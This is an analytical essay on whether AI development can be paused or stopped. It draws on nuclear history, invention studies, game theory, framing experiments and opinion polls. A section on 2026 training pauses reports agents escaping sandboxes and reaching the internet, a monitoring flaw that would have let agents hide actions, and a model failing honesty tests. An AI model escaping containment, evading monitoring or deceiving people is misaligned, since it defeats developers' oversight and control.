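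The need for tacit skill limits the spread of AI much less than that of nuclear weapons, because much of what AI developers achieve is stored in files. Anyone who copies a model's weights has everything the model learned, even if nobody understands how it works, whereas obtaining a warhead doesn't give someone the skill to make another. People who copy the weights can also adapt the model without knowing how to train one from scratch. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by adapting an existing model.

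Training a new frontier model takes tacit skill. When Meta trained a large language model in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures alone forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, and they had to judge when to intervene and what to change. If AI companies closed and their staff moved to other work, some of this know-how would disappear. But the papers and code would remain, and, unlike a warhead, any surviving model could help people relearn the rest.

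Chip manufacture is the part of AI that most resembles bomb-making. Factories that make advanced chips depend on thousands of specialists and on machines sold by only one company, ASML in the Netherlands. If those factories stopped for 20 years, restarting them might be as difficult as remaking Fogbank, and the chips already in data centres would gradually fail. Closing chip factories would therefore make AI harder to recover than deleting models would, but it would also cut off the supply of chips for hospitals, cars and telephones.

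### Whether inventions are inevitable

People who think technologies are inevitable often point to simultaneous invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on February 14, 1876, so people would still have had telephones without Bell.

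A long list of simultaneous inventions is weaker evidence for inevitability than it looks, because there may also be many possible inventions that nobody made. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, two or more people reach for the same apple in 264 cases, which represent simultaneous discoveries, but nobody reaches for 368 of the apples. When there are as many people as apples, the share that nobody reaches for is about e^−1, or 37 percent.

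The apple example also shows why Bostrom's conjecture may still be right in the long run. If the same 1,000 people return to the tree for four more rounds, only about seven apples will remain untouched. The conjecture would fail only if people left the same apple alone in every round, because they couldn't reach it or kept choosing not to pick it.

Bell and Gray also lived in the same country, read about the same experiments and hoped to sell to the same customers. Their case shows that the invention of the telephone did not depend on one man, but it does not show what would happen in a society that did not want telephones. Societies that had no contact with each other are a better test. People in Eurasia and the Americas independently invented farming and writing. However, people in ancient Mexico made small wheeled figures but, as far as anyone knows, never made carts, perhaps because they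 had no large animals to pull them.

Other scholars stress path dependence, the lasting influence of early accidents and choices. Lock-in is one form of it. Schatzberg (2014), in *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, gives the example of wooden aircraft. By the mid-1930s, designers of fast military planes had almost entirely switched to metal. Schatzberg concludes that they preferred it partly because it seemed modern. A few engineers kept working on wood with new synthetic glues, and when aluminium ran short in the Second World War, Britain built the wooden Mosquito, one of the most successful aircraft of the war.

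The Mosquito shows that people had a real choice about how to build aircraft, which is different from choosing whether to have them. Clancy (2022) makes a similar distinction in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* after weighing the research on both sides. He thinks people can greatly influence the timing, order and details of technologies, but he suspects that the major ones tend to appear eventually in some form.

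Clancy's view seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, and it fits the history of AI fairly well. Maas mentions that early funding and attention went to programs that followed explicit rules, which may have delayed neural networks, the kind of system behind today's models, by decades. Neural networks arrived anyway, but a delay that long would give people more time to prepare. Policymakers who accept Clancy's view would still have a lot to decide, including how soon companies build more capable systems and how freely those systems can act.

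### What AI companies held back in 2026

AI companies gave new examples of restraint in the months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many training and testing jobs for its next model, Astra, which it thought might have critically dangerous hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI said it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its later *Path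 to Astra*.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an August 31 post, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated workplaces and computer systems in which models practise.

The next pause followed another escape, in September, when an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. OpenAI fixed these, blocked internet access and resumed training on October 1, but did not announce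 this until October 23. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that its agents had managed to "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet".

Those 11 days were useful to OpenAI, but outsiders can't yet confirm how useful. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had also found weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

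OpenAI also called off the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including some on honesty. The decision kept the model from customers but did not undo the technology, since OpenAI had already trained the model and could use what it learned to build the next one. Withholding a model also removes only some of the danger, as the July breach showed.

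The training pauses were all temporary, and none of them bound a rival. While OpenAI paused, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese companies could carry on, and OpenAI could end each pause whenever it chose. Its two pauses lasted 25 days in total. The best open models trail the best closed ones by four months, so a leading company could pause for 25 days without much risk of open models catching up, but a year-long pause would be three times as long as that lead.

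Some of the changes may last longer than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company that keeps up this monitoring slows its own work a little every day, which is closer to what Amodei asked for than a short stop. But the monitoring is also voluntary, and a competitor that skips it can use that computing power for training.

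### Why delay is easier than abandonment

A ban that is much too weak to prevent a technology for good may still be strong enough to delay it. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that somebody breaks a ban, it has a 59 percent chance of lasting five years but only about one chance in 200 of lasting fifty. For the ban to have a 60 percent chance of lasting fifty years, the yearly chance of a breach would have to be no more than about 1 percent.

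If the chance of somebody breaking a ban stays the same every year, somebody will almost certainly break it eventually, as Bostrom's conjecture implies. But the chance can fall as people find substitutes or lose interest. If it starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the chance that anybody ever breaks the ban is only about 19 percent. The chance seems to have fallen for CFCs, because once factories had switched to other gases, few people had a reason to go back.

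If an agreement banned certain advanced AI systems, the chance each year that someone would build one anyway would probably rise, at least at first. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so more companies and governments could afford to build a forbidden system. To enforce the agreement, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres, or governments would have to limit research into cheaper training as well as training itself.

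A delay is useful only if people use the time. OpenAI spent its September pause repairing known flaws, but nobody has a list of what must be fixed to control a superintelligence. Supporters of a longer delay hope that safety researchers would produce one. Opponents answer that researchers learn most from working with the latest models, so a long halt might stall their work by blocking the systems they need to study.

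## Whether comparisons and a sense of inevitability change what people support

Governments are unlikely to impose a long delay on AI unless many voters want one. Campaigners on both sides therefore try to persuade the public, often by comparing AI with the atomic bomb or by saying that nobody can stop it. It isn't clear that either argument changes what people support, because people can hear a comparison and keep their opinion, and someone who thinks AI is unstoppable may still vote for strict rules.

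### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on how a comparison affects policy views are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky first asked 28 people to imagine either a real wild beast preying on a city or a real virus infecting it. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while those who imagined the virus all wanted to find its source and keep it from spreading.

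They then gave other people a short report about rising crime in Addison, an invented city, and asked what the city should do. In one experiment the reports differed by a single word, calling crime either a "beast" or a "virus". Of those who read about a beast, 71 percent proposed enforcement, such as more police, compared with 54 percent of those who read about a virus. In a later series of experiments, reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), people chose from a list of policies. The metaphor still influenced their choices, though very few thought it had been important.

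Gerard Steen and two colleagues could not reproduce the effect. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) reports four experiments, in which they added a group that read about crime without either metaphor. In two of the experiments, they asked for people's views both before and after the reading. Reading about crime increased people's support for enforcement, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that opinion on crime had shifted and that such experiments need up-to-date materials, and they again found an effect. They may be right, but if the effect depends on carefully chosen materials, it probably doesn't strongly influence ordinary politics.

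Metaphors seem to persuade people a little. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard combined the experiments then available and found an average correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor and changing people's attitudes. That is roughly the difference between 46.5 and 53.5 percent of people agreeing with something.

A speech comparing AI with nuclear weapons usually contains more than one metaphorical word. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, note that earlier overviews mostly covered experiments that changed individual words rather than building a whole message around a comparison. A full comparison might therefore have a larger effect than the average suggests. But a longer message also contains more facts and arguments, so it would be harder to tell whether the comparison itself had persuaded anyone.

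### Experiments on how people describe AI

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told Americans that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, they then gave some of them one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a national security official.
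- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. According to GovAI, it reduced agreement with spending more on military AI by 27 percent. The Hawking article gave the same warning but changed little, so the warning alone can't explain the result. Readers may have trusted Musk more, or Hawking's appeal to humanity may have distracted them from the danger. The result could also be partly chance, because the researchers tested three articles on two policies.

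The experiment can't isolate the effect of the phrase "arms race" on opinion, because everyone in it read about an arms race, including people who saw no article. Americans weakly agreed both with spending more on military AI and with cooperating with China, which shows that people can accept two lessons from the Cold War at once. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (the correlation was −0.05).

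More recent experiments show that messages about AI can change views on policy. In a study of 2,142 Americans, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that people who read about AI's environmental benefits were less supportive of regulating it. But the messages contained claims about what AI does, which could reasonably change someone's mind without any comparison.

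Critics worry that talk about extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic (extinction, present harms or benefits), while a control group read none.

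Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about extinction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

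Seeing five headlines is not much like following the news for years, and the critics' complaint is not only about people's private worries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even if talk of extinction doesn't reduce the public's concern about present harms, it could still affect which problems governments fund and regulate.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether historical comparisons change people's views on AI. In such a test, researchers would randomly assign people to be told that AI is like nuclear weapons, that it is like the printing press, or neither, then ask all of them about the danger and what governments should do. The works that Hatz reviewed cover how scholars use nuclear history, not how the public reacts to it.

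Such an experiment would be large but feasible. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two groups on a question that divides people evenly, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group (16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05²). One group should read about Hiroshima without any mention of AI, because a reminder of mass death might frighten people by itself. Four groups would require 6,400 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

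### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. Kestin objected, for example, that models trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

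In a survey given before and after a public event, the audience estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched both sets of answers for 89 of about 180 people. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

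| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which looks like a much bigger change than the change in the average. People chose from ranges such as 40 to 60 percent, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range, so the median could jump by 20 points even though most people had not changed their answer.

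Newcomers changed their minds more than people who already knew the arguments. The arguments may have persuaded them, but newcomers may also be more easily influenced by a confident speaker. Only ten people called themselves experts, and only two of them changed their estimate, so these numbers are too small to show much.

People who attend a talk with that title are not typical of the public. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a poll that year. Their average estimate of the danger was about three times that of AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

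The study also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour thinking about disaster, or because they guessed what the organisers hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Researchers could test how much the arguments mattered by randomly assigning volunteers to this talk or to an equally gloomy one on another subject, then asking for their estimates again some months later.

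### Which warnings people respond to

Some campaigners think warnings of extinction are a poor way to win public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Participants repeatedly saw sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

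The campaigners offer three explanations. They think people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly growth can accelerate, and find it hard to care about something unlike anything in their own lives. By contrast, many viewers of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This may be why nuclear weapons seem more real to people than a superintelligence does, and why comparing the two might help, though the campaigners did not test such a comparison.

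This kind of test ranks messages against each other, so the one that came last of the 18 may still have persuaded people. The claim that people shut out frightening messages is also doubtful. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on such messages, many of them about health, and found that the messages usually had a modest effect in the intended direction. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do about the danger. It is much less clear what one person can do about superintelligence than about a health risk such as smoking.

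### "One World or None"

The atomic scientists' campaign after the Second World War is the closest thing to a real test of frightening the public about a new technology. In August 1945, days after Hiroshima, Freda Kirchwey, the editor of The Nation, argued in an editorial called "One World or None" that humanity would eventually destroy itself unless an international body controlled the bomb. In January 1946, the chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article with "I write this to frighten you." A book by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, also published in 1946 and also called "One World or None", became a bestseller and then a short film.

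The scientists won one of their demands in 1946, when Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the army, but they did not get international control. In The Bowdoin Orient's *Reflections on science history* (2026), the historian David Hecht summarises fellow historian Megan Barnhart Sethi's explanation for this failure. She argues that the campaign made Americans afraid of nuclear weapons, but that most concluded their country needed to have more of them than any other country.

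It is hard to tell whether the campaign backfired or simply failed. A Gallup poll in the late summer of 1945 found that about seven in ten Americans wanted their country to keep control of the bomb rather than hand it to the United Nations. The main campaign had barely begun, so it can't have created that preference, though it may have strengthened it. Relations with the Soviet Union were also getting worse. According to *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, The Nation observed in October 1945 that fear of a possible enemy was already stronger in politics than the more distant fear of atomic destruction.

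Hecht also qualifies his own lesson by pointing out that warnings about danger came before the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the air, the American ban on DDT and the Montreal Protocol. In the first two cases, opponents accepted the ban once they had an alternative, such as testing underground. Fear may therefore help when people can see an acceptable alternative.

Many Americans also see AI as a contest. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called it important for the country to lead. Someone who fears AI and distrusts China could draw the same conclusion as the Americans in Sethi's account. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries,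 gives this some support. People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support military uses of it, which the researchers had not expected. But some of these people may have meant only that AI is powerful when they rated it risky, and the study can't show that fear caused their support.

However, Americans asked to choose between AI safety and a technological lead have not reacted as Sethi says they did in the 1940s. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The choice may feel less dangerous than it did in 1946 because AI has not yet caused destruction like that of the atomic bombs.

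### Whether people think AI can be stopped

"There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle" is part of a headline about a reader poll. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* concluded that its readers thought it was too late to stop AI. The science website had asked in September 2025 whether people should stop AI before it becomes a threat to the species, and 1,787 readers voted:

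| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Stop now, because the risks are too great | 46% |
| Delay until there are proper safeguards | 30% |
| The benefits will outweigh the risks | 9% |
| AI will never reach that level | 5% |

The article doesn't say how many readers voted that it was too late, but the listed answers add up to 90 percent, so at most about 10 percent could have. The headline is based on the comments, where most people apparently thought it was too late. Among those who voted, 76 percent wanted to stop or delay AI. Some readers may have held both views, voting for what they wanted and commenting on what they expected.

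The poll can't show what the public thinks, because readers chose whether to take part. The invitation was also alarming. Afifi-Sabet's *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI* asked whether to stop AI before it could "snuff us out at the snap of its fingers".

Pollsters do not seem to have asked a representative sample directly whether anyone could still stop AI. The closest evidence comes from a Future of Life Institute survey, in which 73 percent wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, but about half expected companies to develop it quickly with minimal safeguards. Because these figures add up to more than 100 percent, at least about 23 percent must have wanted slow development while expecting fast development. But people who expect fast development may still believe it could be prevented.

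A sense of powerlessness seems common. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. (Two of the campaigners behind the message test work there.) Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents saw AI as something that happens to them. They also report that 42 percent thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did.

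Public opinion has been less fatalistic than some pollsters assumed. In 2024 Daniel Colson, whose AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation, told Time that the public did not see stopping AI as an option. Two years later, Politico's poll found that more Americans supported a pause than opposed one.

### How the belief could make itself true

A voter who believes nothing can stop AI has little reason to write to a politician about it or choose a candidate because of it. Politicians then hear about AI from few voters and spend their time on other subjects. Companies face no new rules and keep building, which the voter takes as evidence that she was right.

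Politicians can also believe that AI is inevitable. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which people from the industry often described it that way. William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA said, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Richard Blumenthal knew that many experts wanted a pause but concluded that one was not feasible. His belief may have kept him from supporting a pause, but he still wanted strong regulation. In September 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most advanced AI to have a licence.

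People may also come to like what they can't prevent. Shortly before the 2000 American presidential election, Aaron Kay and two colleagues gave people different accounts of which candidate was likely to win. The more likely a candidate's victory seemed, the better people thought it would be, even if they supported his opponent. If the same happens with AI, people who hear that it is unstoppable might become less opposed to it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

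The belief can also affect companies, as a simple example from game theory shows. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to pause. If both pause, each gains 10, because the world is safer. A company that pauses alone loses 5, and one that keeps building gains nothing. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, it expects 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 15*p* − 5, from pausing, so it does better by pausing if *p* is more than a third. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If both put the chance at one in five, both will build, and if both put it at one in two, both will pause. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each company will pause if it is assured that the other will too.

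### When the belief is a sound reading of competition

People who call AI unstoppable often mean that competition leaves companies and governments no real choice. Suppose a company that builds while its rival pauses gains 15 by taking the rival's customers. If *p* is the chance that the rival pauses, building is worth 15*p*, which is always 5 more than pausing. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, so building is the better choice even for a company that trusts its rival to pause. In that case, it is realistic rather than defeatist to expect both companies to keep building.

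A government can still change the result by fining any company that keeps building. If the fine is more than 5, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The belief may therefore be correct about companies only when no such law is enforced. It is harder to dismiss for countries, because no world government can fine them, and each country would need a way to check on the other and penalize cheating.

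Hecht thinks technologies easily acquire an "aura of inevitability" that hides people's choices. He says companies are rushing ahead with AI because nobody wants to be left behind, not because the technology compels them to. People who think AI's advance is inevitable could agree and still argue that competitive pressure is very hard to remove. The disagreement is mostly about whether governments can change the incentives, and history offers some evidence on that question but can't settle it.

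Some people who describe AI as a race also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that leading technology companies have promoted the race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Voters have good reason to be suspicious when a company says nobody can stop its product, although the company's interest doesn't make the claim false.

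Someone who thinks competition makes AI hard to stop can still support other measures. One Live Science reader called AI an international arms race with no good way to stop it, but also wrote that safeguards were necessary. Another proposed taxing the training of larger models more heavily.

Researchers don't know how often believing that AI is inevitable weakens people's support for action. A poll showing that fatalistic people support regulation less would not prove that fatalism was the cause, because people who dislike regulation may find it convenient to say that it can't work. Researchers could instead tell a randomly chosen group how governments phased out CFCs, check whether this made AI seem easier to stop, and then ask everyone in the study whether they would support a treaty.
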